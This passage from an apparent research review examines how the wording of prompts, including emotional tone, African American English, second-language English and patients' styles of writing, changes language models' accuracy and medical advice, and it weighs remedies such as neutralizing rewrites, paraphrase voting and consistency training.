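The neutralized versions are also a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of emotion than the padded paraphrases, because they share most of the emotional versions' rewording. Emotional language lowered the open models' GSM8K scores by a further 3.9 points relative to the neutralized versions, but lowered the frontier models' scores by only 0.8.

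## Dialect, second-language English and patients' own words

If a model does badly with a dialect, the errors fall repeatedly on the group of people who speak it, whereas errors on a particular paraphrase fall on whoever happens to choose that wording.

Average accuracy across wordings doesn't show whether some users get worse answers than others. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of problems in each of nine wordings and 70 percent in a tenth. If every user picks among the ten at random, each gets correct answers 88 percent of the time. If the tenth wording is the dialect of one user in ten, those users get correct answers 70 percent of the time and everyone else 90 percent, but the average is still 88 percent.

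Researchers therefore treat a lower score on dialect as unequal service as well as a failure of invariance. Speakers are worse off whether the model fails because of the grammar, the rarity of such text in its training data or a stereotype about them. They could switch to Standard English, but that is extra work that other users don't have to do. The test does need to resemble what members of the group write, because an exaggerated dialect would overstate the harm.

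Models can also use dialect to infer who is writing. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared ratings of texts in Standard English and in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models rated the African American English texts as less professional and their writers as less educated. They also all rated these texts as more likely to express anger, although the difference was significant for only nine models. Putting a problem into dialect therefore changes the writer's apparent demographic group as well as the wording, and some models may even treat it as a change in emotion.

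Models may also respond to other signs of a user's background. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models did worst for users who had both less formal education and weaker English.

### Reasoning problems in African American English

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) had speakers of the dialect write their benchmark, ReDial. It contains 1,216 problems from seven existing collections, each in Standardized English and in African American Vernacular English, another name for the same dialect. There are 314 programming, 362 logic, 300 math and 240 planning problems. In the planning problems, the model has to work out how quickly someone can finish a set of tasks when some can be done at the same time.

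Thirteen speakers rewrote the problems to sound natural while keeping every number and condition. Those who rewrote the programming problems had a background in computer science. Other speakers then checked that the text sounded natural, and non-speakers checked the facts. GPT-4o flagged possible remaining errors, and people reviewed them all. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, first in Standard English and then in the dialect, for some of the 13 models.

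| Model | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 → 86.6 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 → 81.0 | 86.8 → 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 → 71.6 | 82.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 → 59.9 | 75.9 → 71.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9 → 48.0 | 48.8 → 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 → 21.4 | 30.5 → 25.2 |

The drop was significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. With the plain prompt, the models lost an average of 9.0 points on planning, 6.9 on programming, 6.2 on math and 5.8 on logic. The math and logic figures assume that Lin and colleagues accidentally swapped those two column headings, since their overall scores add up only if the column labeled "logic" covers 300 problems and the one labeled "math" covers 362.

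With the headings corrected, GPT-4o solved 93.3 percent of the math problems in Standard English and 93.0 percent in the dialect, a difference of one problem. Most of its 11.6-point overall drop came from planning, where its score fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. That loss shrank to 10 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the model could evidently understand most of the dialect versions.

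Lin and colleagues also tested whether dialect is harder than other unfamiliar text. They added typos to the Standard English problems until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the dialect, measured by perplexity. Llama-3.1-70B and the medium-sized Phi-3 still did worse on the dialect. In another test, a program inserted grammatical features of the dialect into the Standard English problems. Accuracy fell as the program added more features, but it stayed higher than on the dialect versions people had written.

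They conclude that models also struggle with the dialect's conversational habits, such as "wrap it up" where the original had "encode the answer". That is plausible, but neither test included problems that people had rewritten in Standard English. Someone rewriting a whole problem in any dialect may drop a detail or change wording the model had memorized. One programming prompt says "you gon' write a python function", followed by a name, and GPT-4o missed that it should give the function that name. Without a Standard English rewrite that states the name just as indirectly, it's unclear whether "gon'" caused the mistake.

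### Exam questions and explanations

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard into African American English. Their instructions described 11 grammatical features and left out phonetic spellings such as "dat". Native speakers rated a sample of the converted sentences 8 out of 10 for realism on average. The table shows the average accuracy of seven models when they wrote out their reasoning.

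| Subject | Standard English | African American English | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and math | 64.4 | 57.1 | 7.3 |
| Social science | 70.5 | 59.4 | 11.0 |
| Humanities | 65.7 | 55.4 | 10.3 |
| Logic | 47.0 | 43.2 | 3.8 |

Dialect may not account for all of these large losses. Kostić and colleagues' synonym edits lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points without changing the dialect. Zhou and colleagues report that converting the questions back to Standard English preserved 93.7 percent of their meaning. If the conversion changed the meaning of about 6 percent of the questions, those faulty questions could account for more than half of the average loss.

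The study also compared the models' explanations, which were in Standard English whichever dialect the question used. Explanations for African American English questions were easier to read. On a 100-point scale where higher scores mean simpler text, GPT-4's average rose from 40.5 to 48.5 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 46.9 to 58.0. These explanations also contained more pronouns, more words about social relationships and more positive emotion words.

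A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse, and some students might prefer it. But simplifying because of a student's dialect assumes something about what the student can understand. Every model's answers also varied more for the dialect versions when the models answered 100 of the questions ten times each.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested several dialects and found that accuracy fell most for Singaporean and African American English, by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU. These figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly in Standard English. They therefore include answers that became wrong in dialect but none that became right, and overstate the net loss.

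### Second-language English and mixed languages

Learners of English make mistakes that can obscure a problem's meaning, so it is hard to write a realistic test that keeps every fact clear. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted six benchmarks, including GSM8K, into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English, one for each combination of ten first languages and two proficiency levels. They found typical errors by running a grammar checker on essays by learners with each first language. One model then replaced advanced words and added the errors one at a time, while another checked after each step that the meaning was the same.

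Accuracy fell by up to 12.5 percent on the dialects and 46.3 percent on second-language English. The second figure is the largest drop among 840 combinations of model, benchmark and variety, so it is a poor guide to what a typical learner would experience. Some of the conversions also make the problem unclear. In one, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", and in the next sentence he sells "20% this one". A learner might write this, but a human tutor would probably ask what it meant, and a model that gets the answer wrong may have made a reasonable guess.

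In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied writing tasks, such as drafting a message or editing a text. They took requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each into English at different levels of skill. Its instructions set a level from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). Thirty-four open models replied to 5,000 of these prompts, and a model judge rated the replies from 1 to 5. To keep a poor translation from misleading the judge, the researchers also gave it a good one.

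Raising one quality of the prompt by one level increased the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but poorly organized prompts with a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. This matters because many people use these tools to make up for limited English.

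Content had one of the two largest effects, but it isn't purely a matter of wording. The translator's instructions for the lowest level specify ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", and no model can fully make up for a request that leaves out what the user wants. Mechanics is a fairer test of whether wording alone changes the answer, and its effect was about as large, so it is surprising that Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and organization. Better grammar made little difference, and in a comparison of prompts with similar meanings it went with slightly worse replies.

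Many bilingual people also mix two languages in one message. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested models on questions in 16 such mixtures and found that performance dropped by about 11 percent on average. Models did better when the languages were more densely mixed, which suggests that mixing alone doesn't cause the errors.

### Typos, doubt and drama in patients' messages

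How patients write could affect what care a model recommends. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited about 200 messages from cancer patients and Reddit users in nine ways, each meant to represent a group of patients. For example, typos and extra spaces represented people with limited English or little experience with computers, uncertain language represented people with health anxiety, and "colorful", exclamatory language represented people who tend to dramatize.

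Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message. Llama-3-8B, one of the four, then labelled whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or have a test or referral. The table shows, as percentages, how often the edits changed the advice on managing at home and how often a model wrongly switched to recommending home care for someone who needed more. Both figures exclude the changes seen when the models answered the original messages again.

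| Edit | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The first column counts changes in both directions, although MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported it as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. Other changes offset the new errors, so overall accuracy on these messages didn't fall. The new errors still matter because telling a sick patient to stay home is usually more dangerous than recommending an unnecessary visit.

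The study compared the edits with repeat runs but not with ordinary paraphrases. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased similar messages, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about home care 6 to 14 percent of the time, so some of the changes in the table may be due to rewording of any kind. Extra spaces and capital letters leave every word in place, so rewording can't explain the changes seen with those edits.

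Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam cases, presented either as written or as simulated conversations. Every edit lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Oddly, removing a patient's gender, adding spaces and switching to capitals all lowered it by about the same amount. Something common to all the edited runs may have caused part of the drop. Rerunning the unedited cases through the same steps would test this.

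### Medical students as a comparison

Many of the same researchers then compared models with people in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They collected 800 clinical texts, some original cases and some edited versions. Four models and 36 medical students answered the three questions about care, with three students reading each text. The researchers conclude that gender and style edits affected the models more than they affected the students, whom the paper calls clinicians.

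This conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. If P(a, b) is the share of cases with answer a before the edit and b after it:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))], summed over the possible pairs of answers

Gourabathina and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of steadier judgment. But the value is also low when someone gives nearly the same answer to every case, because there is little variation to predict. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral. This example shows the problem for 100 cases, using logarithms to base 2:

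| | "Yes" before the edit | Answers changed by the edit | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Student | 50 | 20 (10 each way) | 0.28 |

The student changes 20 answers and the model changes none, yet the student has the higher score. The lower values for models therefore don't show that the edits affected them more. Flip rates for both groups would be better evidence, if compared with repeat runs for the models and second readings for the students.

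In another part of the study, GPT-4 turned 100 exam cases into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarized what the patient had said. The students recommended home care over 30 percent more often, and tests or referrals 20 percent less often, when they worked from the summaries instead of the original cases. The models' recommendations hardly changed on average.

The students may have been right to change their answers. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so a summary could leave out a symptom or test result that called for more care. A reader with good judgment should respond to such a change in the relevant facts. The models advised almost everyone against home care, so they had little room to become more cautious.

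### The same illness in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) changed the text much more in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. A Gemini model retold 1,000 medical exam cases in three ways: as a clinician, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who speaks in terms of family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the exam questions.

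Average accuracy was 63.5 percent with the clinical voice, 54.6 percent with the financial voice and 53.1 percent with the cultural voice. Every model did worse with both patient voices, and the estimated loss was 9.6 points (95 percent interval 8.2 to 11.0). Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gap was no smaller.

One case describes a patient with a form of dementia that doesn't cause hallucinations. The clinical version has the phrase "no hallucinations", while in the cultural version the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis, but given the cultural version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. The models seem to have treated the mention of spirits as a symptom even though the patient denied seeing any.

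The clinical version is also a retelling, so rewriting alone can't explain the gap. But the patient versions were more than twice as long, only about half gave the patient's age as a number, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. To check whether these differences mattered, Singh and colleagues looked at the 106 questions where both patient versions gave the age and added at most one such detail. The gap there was 6.5 points (2.6 to 10.5). In another 84 cases, the financial version happened to include the entire original text after the patient's story, and the gap was still 6.8 points. Missing facts therefore can't explain the whole effect, though distraction by the added story might.

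Three physicians reviewed 300 of the retellings and found no changed facts, but they rated the cultural voice as less realistic than the clinical one. The physicians did not answer the exam questions themselves, so the study can't show whether doctors would also make more mistakes with these patients. Having a model first restate the patient's account in clinical language roughly halved the gap.

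### Models and physicians

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the medical students with ten physicians with an average of 12 years of experience. The benchmark has 6,232 texts based on 1,954 cases, and the physicians read 2,454 of the texts. Five models and the physicians answered the same three questions about home care, visits and tests. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original text.

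The tone edits were slight. One patient's complaint became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The table shows accuracy averaged over the three questions and how many points it changed after each type of edit. The last column covers all the edits but only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

| | Original accuracy | Gender edits | Tone edits | Physicians' answer unchanged |
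|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | −2.2 | −5.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −3.4 | −10.9 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | −2.2 | −8.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | −10.4 | −18.5 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | −15.0 | −15.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | −3.3 | −2.4 | −1.3 |

Physicians' accuracy also fell after the tone edits, although Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on these studies, had told MIT News in 2025 that models are fragile to changes "that human clinicians are not". Much of the physicians' drop may have other causes. The researchers edited tone only in messages from cancer patients and Reddit users, which were slightly harder than the other cases, and that difference accounts for about 2 points of the drop. Each physician's answer to an original text also helped determine which answer counted as correct, but answers to edited texts did not. This would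 lower physicians' accuracy on edited texts even if the edits had no effect, and it may explain most of the 2.2-point drop after gender edits.

The physicians could also look more consistent than they are because some of them might have remembered their earlier answer to the same case. Gourabathina and colleagues say that no physician saw two versions of the same case, but the Reddit cases had five versions with about three readings each. Ten physicians can't provide about 15 readings of a case unless some of them see it more than once.

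The physicians' majority answer changed in 9 to 27 percent of the cases with a tone edit, depending on the question and the edit. It also changed in 10 to 23 percent of the cases with a gender edit, so much of the change is probably ordinary disagreement between physicians. The last column includes only cases where the majority answer stayed the same, so the physicians' own figure there means little. The models' figures in that column are better evidence that models change their advice when physicians don't. GPT-4o and Llama lost about 3.5 points, and Qwen lost 13.

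The two studies of practical care advice found errors in opposite directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, the edits led models to recommend too little care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models already recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The studies used mostly different models and different prompts. The earlier paper also warns that its results show that advice changes, but not that it reliably changes in one direction.

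*Sense and Sensitivity* also has no neutral paraphrase for comparison. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost about 15 points whether the edit changed the patient's gender or the tone, which suggests that it may react to almost any edit. Giving the physicians and the models the same calm paraphrases would show how much of each drop is due to tone.

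## Removing the perturbation before the model answers

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its input or how it reaches an answer. The most direct remedy for emotional wording is neutralization, in which a program rewrites the problem in a neutral tone before the model solves it.

### Neutralization

In *TEMPER*, the neutralizer is the same translator that made the emotional versions, run in the opposite direction. Dokme and colleagues count 6,388 cases where a model solved an original problem but failed an emotional version. In 4,488 of these (70 percent), the model solved the neutralized version. This figure overstates the benefit because it leaves out problems that a model solved in emotional wording but failed after neutralization. Any new wording might also have fixed some of the failures. The table shows the net effect with the plain prompt, in percentage points.

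| Test | Models | Lost to emotional wording | Regained by neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Open | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K | Frontier | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| MultiArith | Open | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| MultiArith | Frontier | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Open | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Frontier | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Neutralization clearly helps the open models, though some of the gain is unrelated to emotion. On MultiArith, Mistral-7B solved 52.0 percent of the original problems, 53.5 percent of the emotional versions and 61.3 percent of the neutralized ones, so the translator probably also makes some problems easier to follow.

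The frontier models regained only about a third of their loss on GSM8K, and GPT-5.4 regained nothing. The neutralizer changed the problem itself in 2 to 3 percent of cases, for example by dropping "each". Dokme and colleagues replaced the faulty versions they found, so the gains in the table come mostly from checked rewrites. If a system skipped that check and 2 percent of its rewrites led to wrong answers, the frontier models would lose more than they gained.

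The choice of translator matters too. When the researchers built one on Mistral-7B, they had to discard 41 percent of its pairs. On the remaining pairs, twelve open models given the chain-of-thought prompt averaged 81.3 percent on the emotional versions and 81.0 percent on the neutralized ones.

Dokme and colleagues also treat the recovery as evidence that tone caused the original loss. The translator isn't given the original problem, so it can't restore a fact that the emotional version left out. They argue that if the model answers the neutralized version correctly, the emotional version must have contained the necessary facts. In one example that supports them, the sad version of the hydrogen question left out that the hydrogen would serve as fuel. The neutralized version left this out too, but the model answered it correctly, so the missing fact alone didn't cause the original failure.

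But a translator can also fix an unclear sentence by guessing what it meant. In one original problem, 600 employees and 21 guides go on a tour, and the question is how many people there are in total. In the fearful version, the guides watch "from the shadows" and the question is how many people are "trapped on this tour", which could mean only the 600 employees. In the neutralized version, the question is how many people were on the tour. If a model gets the fearful version wrong and the neutralized version right, it may be because the question is clearer rather than because the emotion is gone.

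The GSM8K loss that remains after neutralization is about the same for open and frontier models. Leftover emotion is an unlikely cause because it should hurt the weaker open models more. Tone, or something closely tied to it, probably explains most of the open models' loss but less than half of the frontier models'.

### Telling the model to ignore the tone

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to disregard the emotion. Dokme and colleagues tested an instruction to focus on the math and "ignore any emotional, dramatic, or non-functional language". They report that it helped two of eight models, made no difference to one and increased the loss for five.

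The evidence of harm is weaker than it looks because the paper's figures for the loss without the instruction don't match its main results. The table gives both in percentage points. The first column is calculated from the main chain-of-thought results on the same 900 problems.

| Model | Loss in the main results | Reported loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
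| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The instruction seems to double the loss for Qwen-2.5-3B, but compared with the main results it adds only half a point. By the same comparison, the apparent harm to Qwen-2.5-7B becomes a slight benefit. Only Mistral-Small-24B shows a large improvement by either comparison, so the instruction isn't a reliable remedy.

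Singh and colleagues got a similarly weak result when they told models to "ignore how the patient describes their symptoms". The instruction reduced the accuracy gap between the clinical voice and the two patient voices from 9.8 to 8.5 points, mainly because accuracy with the clinical voice fell by 1.3 points. Accuracy with the patient voices rose by only 0.1 points.

### Restating the facts first

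Singh and colleagues had more success with a method they call Rewrite-then-Reason. The model first turns the patient's account into a short clinical case. It is instructed to keep every symptom, denial, number and remedy, to drop emotions, metaphors and money worries, and to add nothing. The same model then answers the exam question from this rewrite, without seeing the patient's words.

In Extract-then-Reason, the model instead fills in a fixed form with fields such as age, symptoms and medications, and then answers from the form. The table shows accuracy for the 11 models that could follow these instructions.

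| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Chain of thought | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Chain of thought with the instruction | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Rewrite-then-Reason | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |
| Extract-then-Reason | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |

Rewriting the question halves the accuracy gap between the patient's voice and the clinical voice, but it gives patients no more correct answers than chain of thought does. Chain of thought leaves a larger gap because it also improves answers to questions in the clinical voice. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but haven't tested this.

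After rewriting, 8 of 11 models correctly diagnosed the dementia case in the cultural voice, up from 2, and 5 did so in the financial voice, also up from 2. Some of the overall benefit comes from the second step, where the model sees the exam question in its original wording. Rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points on the 207 cases where both patient accounts already included that wording, and by 5.6 points on the rest.

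The rewrites also contain invented facts, despite the instruction to add nothing. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34 percent gave an age in years that the patient hadn't stated, typically off by eight years. Between 19 and 29 percent included a measurement or dose that wasn't in the account. The rewrites left out nearly a fifth of the clinical facts, and Singh and colleagues estimate that these omissions account for most of the remaining gap.

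Extraction lost more than a quarter of the facts in the patients' accounts. It narrowed the gap mostly by making the answers worse for everyone, and patients were better off when the model answered their accounts directly.

### Voting over paraphrases

A system can try several wordings and take a vote instead of replacing the user's wording. In the simpler version, self-consistency, the model answers the same text several times and the most common answer is kept. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, had the model write K paraphrases and answer each N/K times, for N answers in total. With 40 answers spread over eight paraphrases, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 79.3 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 76.3 percent for 40 answers to the original text. GPT-4 solved 98 of 100 problems either way.

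Relying on a single paraphrase is risky. In the same study, 11.7 percent of paraphrases raised accuracy by more than 25 points, but 13 percent lowered it by more than 25 points.

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tested newer models on six benchmarks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, voting over paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.8 points compared with a single answer, while voting over repeated answers raised it by 0.9. On a multilingual test, paraphrases added 2.75 points for Haiku but only 0.25 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, or one question in 400.

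Taking a majority vote across paraphrases of a problem favors the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a model has an independent 70 percent chance of solving each of five paraphrases, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent and the wrong answers all agree, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

Taking a vote over several answers can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), agreement between differently worded prompts on a labeling task was 0.71 when each label came from a single prompt. It rose to about 0.95 when each label came from a vote over ten prompts, but the labels weren't necessarily more accurate. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when all eight answers to a medical question agreed, they were still wrong 13 to 22 percent of the time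 on three question sets.

Varying the solution method may be more useful than varying the wording. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that voting over the same number of answers helped more when those answers covered more ways of solving the problem.

None of these studies started from emotionally worded problems, so they don't show whether voting would narrow the gap between calm and angry versions. Voting couldn't restore a fact missing from the angry version, because every paraphrase would lack it too.

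### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning makes models more accurate but removes little of the effect of tone or voice. Chain of thought reduced the open models' accuracy loss on emotional GSM8K problems by about a point, and adding eight worked examples didn't eliminate it. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before answering, still fell from 97.0 to 94.4 percent with the plain prompt.

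Reasoning can also make a model's mistakes more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two Qwen3 models answer each question eight times with their reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular answer a. If a model got the Elvis problem wrong six times, answering 234 four times and 90 twice, C would be (12 + 2) / 30, or 0.47. On a set of 500 competition problems, reasoning raised C for the smaller model from 0.38 to 0.51, and C rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning was still worthwhile, because it cut the share of problems with mostly wrong answers by a factor of 2.7. But when a reasoning model misreads a problem,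 a vote among its answers is less likely to reveal the mistake.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found a related limit when testing 150 competition problems. When the majority vote among 16 answers was wrong, often none of the 16 was right, and more reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Running programs corrected more errors than it introduced.

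### Handing the calculation to code

Running a program avoids arithmetic errors, but the model still has to read the problem before it can write the program. If it misreads the disgusted Elvis problem, it will write 18 × (5 + 8), and the computer will return 234.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, May 2026) compared chain of thought with two ways of using code. Claude Haiku 4.5 either wrote a single program or wrote and ran code one step at a time, which let it correct errors along the way. The test used 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, where the second version of each problem has new names and numbers. In the table, "broken" and "repaired" mean the same as before.

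| Method | Original, % correct | Changed version, % correct | Broken | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 | 11 |

Code didn't make the model more robust, and the differences between the methods weren't significant (p = 0.096). Code seemed to do worse than chain of thought largely because of one problem, which appeared 11 times with different names and numbers. Each code method failed 9 of these versions, while chain of thought failed 2. This difference of seven accounts for about half of the single-program method's extra failures relative to chain of thought, and roughly all of the step-by-step code method's extra failures. The problem is also ambiguous, because someone buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis" and it isn't clear which cannolis count.

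The experiment tested one model and didn't change the tone, so it is only indirect evidence about emotional wording. But there is other evidence that phrasing affects the code a model writes. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) studied models that translate mathematical statements into formal code. After most kinds of paraphrase, only 40 to 60 percent of the translations were still equivalent by an automatic test.

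### What each remedy costs

The gains below come from different tests and models, so they are only a rough guide. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Remedy | Extra work per problem | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore tone | A few added sentences | Little or mixed |
| Neutralization | One short rewrite by a small model | +3.9 for open and +0.8 for frontier models on emotional GSM8K |
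| Rewrite-then-Reason | One rewrite of up to 512 tokens | +3.9 with patient voices |
| Extract-then-Reason | One form of up to 600 tokens | −3.2 with patient voices |
| Chain of thought | Up to 1,280 tokens instead of 128 | +4.0 with patient voices |
| Voting over paraphrases | Two to six times the cost of one answer | +1.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Code | One program, or up to 15 rounds of code | −1.1 to −1.6 compared with chain of thought |

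Money may be better spent on a stronger model than on voting. In Kozodoi and colleagues' multilingual test, Haiku scored 82.5 percent with voting, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.5 percent with a single answer.

### When the wording is evidence

Rewriting is fairly safe for arithmetic, where tone rarely matters, but riskier in medicine, where distress can be a symptom. Singh and colleagues' extraction instructions remove words such as "scared" and "worried", which could be the main evidence of an anxiety disorder. They also remove mentions of home remedies, some of which interact with prescription drugs, and of delays in seeking care because of cost, which can show how long an illness has gone untreated.

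*Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) shows that a general-purpose rewriting tool can remove such evidence. One writer described "feeling hated, alone, unworthy, and violated". The tool kept "alone" but dropped "violated", which might indicate an assault, and added that the writer felt "as if I had done something wrong".

Translating a dialect into the standard language can remove facts that the dialect expresses through grammar. In African American English, "my chest be hurting" means that the pain keeps coming back, so a translation into "my chest is hurting" loses a clinically important detail. *ViDia2Std* (2026) converted Vietnamese dialects into the standard language before a program judged whether each sentence was positive or negative. Accuracy improved overall, but 5 percent of the sentences went from being judged correctly to being judged incorrectly,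 some because the conversion had changed their meaning.

An automatic check may not catch these losses. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) tones down emotional text and measures how often the result contradicts the original. A rewrite that only leaves out "violated" doesn't contradict the original, so this measure would miss the omission. A better check would also test whether the rewrite still implies everything in the original.

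*AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats separating emotion from fact as a merit in medical summaries, because emotional descriptions give doctors more to read and can lead to unnecessary treatment. A system can separate the two without deleting either. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving models the patient's full account together with the extracted facts. Accuracy with the patient voices rose by 1.4 points over a direct answer, and the gap fell to 6.5 points. The improvement was smaller than with rewriting, but the model still had everything the patient had said.

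## Training models to give the same answer

Rewriting and voting have to be repeated for every question, and they leave the model as sensitive to wording as before. A developer who can change the model's weights can instead use consistency training, which teaches it to respond alike to different versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) covers the many methods with one formula:

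loss = average of d(f(x), f(x′))

Here x and x′ are two versions of a prompt, f is whatever should match, such as the model's output or hidden state, and d is the distance between f(x) and f(x′). The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so training for agreement alone could reinforce a mistake. In practice, researchers also need known answers, a reward for good responses, or a version of the prompt that the model already handles well.

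### Mixing rewordings into the training data

The simplest method is to train on several wordings of each problem, all with the same correct answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The training data came from 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for each example's details. The tests used 11 datasets with different tasks and templates.

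Training on more templates generally raised scores and made them vary less between wordings, though each extra template helped less than the one before. Shuffling all the wordings together worked better than two schedules with more structure on three of the four models. Those three models scored 1.4 to 2.6 points higher with shuffling than when trained on a single template. But shuffling didn't reliably make the models treat different wordings of the same example alike.

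Models might learn more from harder paraphrases. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause another model to answer a factual question wrongly. The small model got no reward for a paraphrase that a judge model classified as changing the question's meaning. In a small follow-up experiment, training on these paraphrases made models more accurate on reworded questions.

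The generator can also easily cause a wrong answer by writing a faulty paraphrase. On one set of questions, the judge accepted only 87 percent of the generator's paraphrases. If the judge accepted a faulty one and it entered the training data with the original answer, it would teach the model to ignore the question's meaning.

### Comparing outputs and merging gradients

Mixing wordings doesn't tell the model which texts are versions of the same problem. A method called PPCL adds that information by penalizing differences between the model's outputs:

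loss = L_CE + λ · JSD(P, P′)

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer. P and P′ are the model's average probabilities for the next token under the two wordings, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In Sadrieh's tests, PPCL gave the best results of any method on Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one template. On the Llama models, it made outputs for different wordings more alike on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

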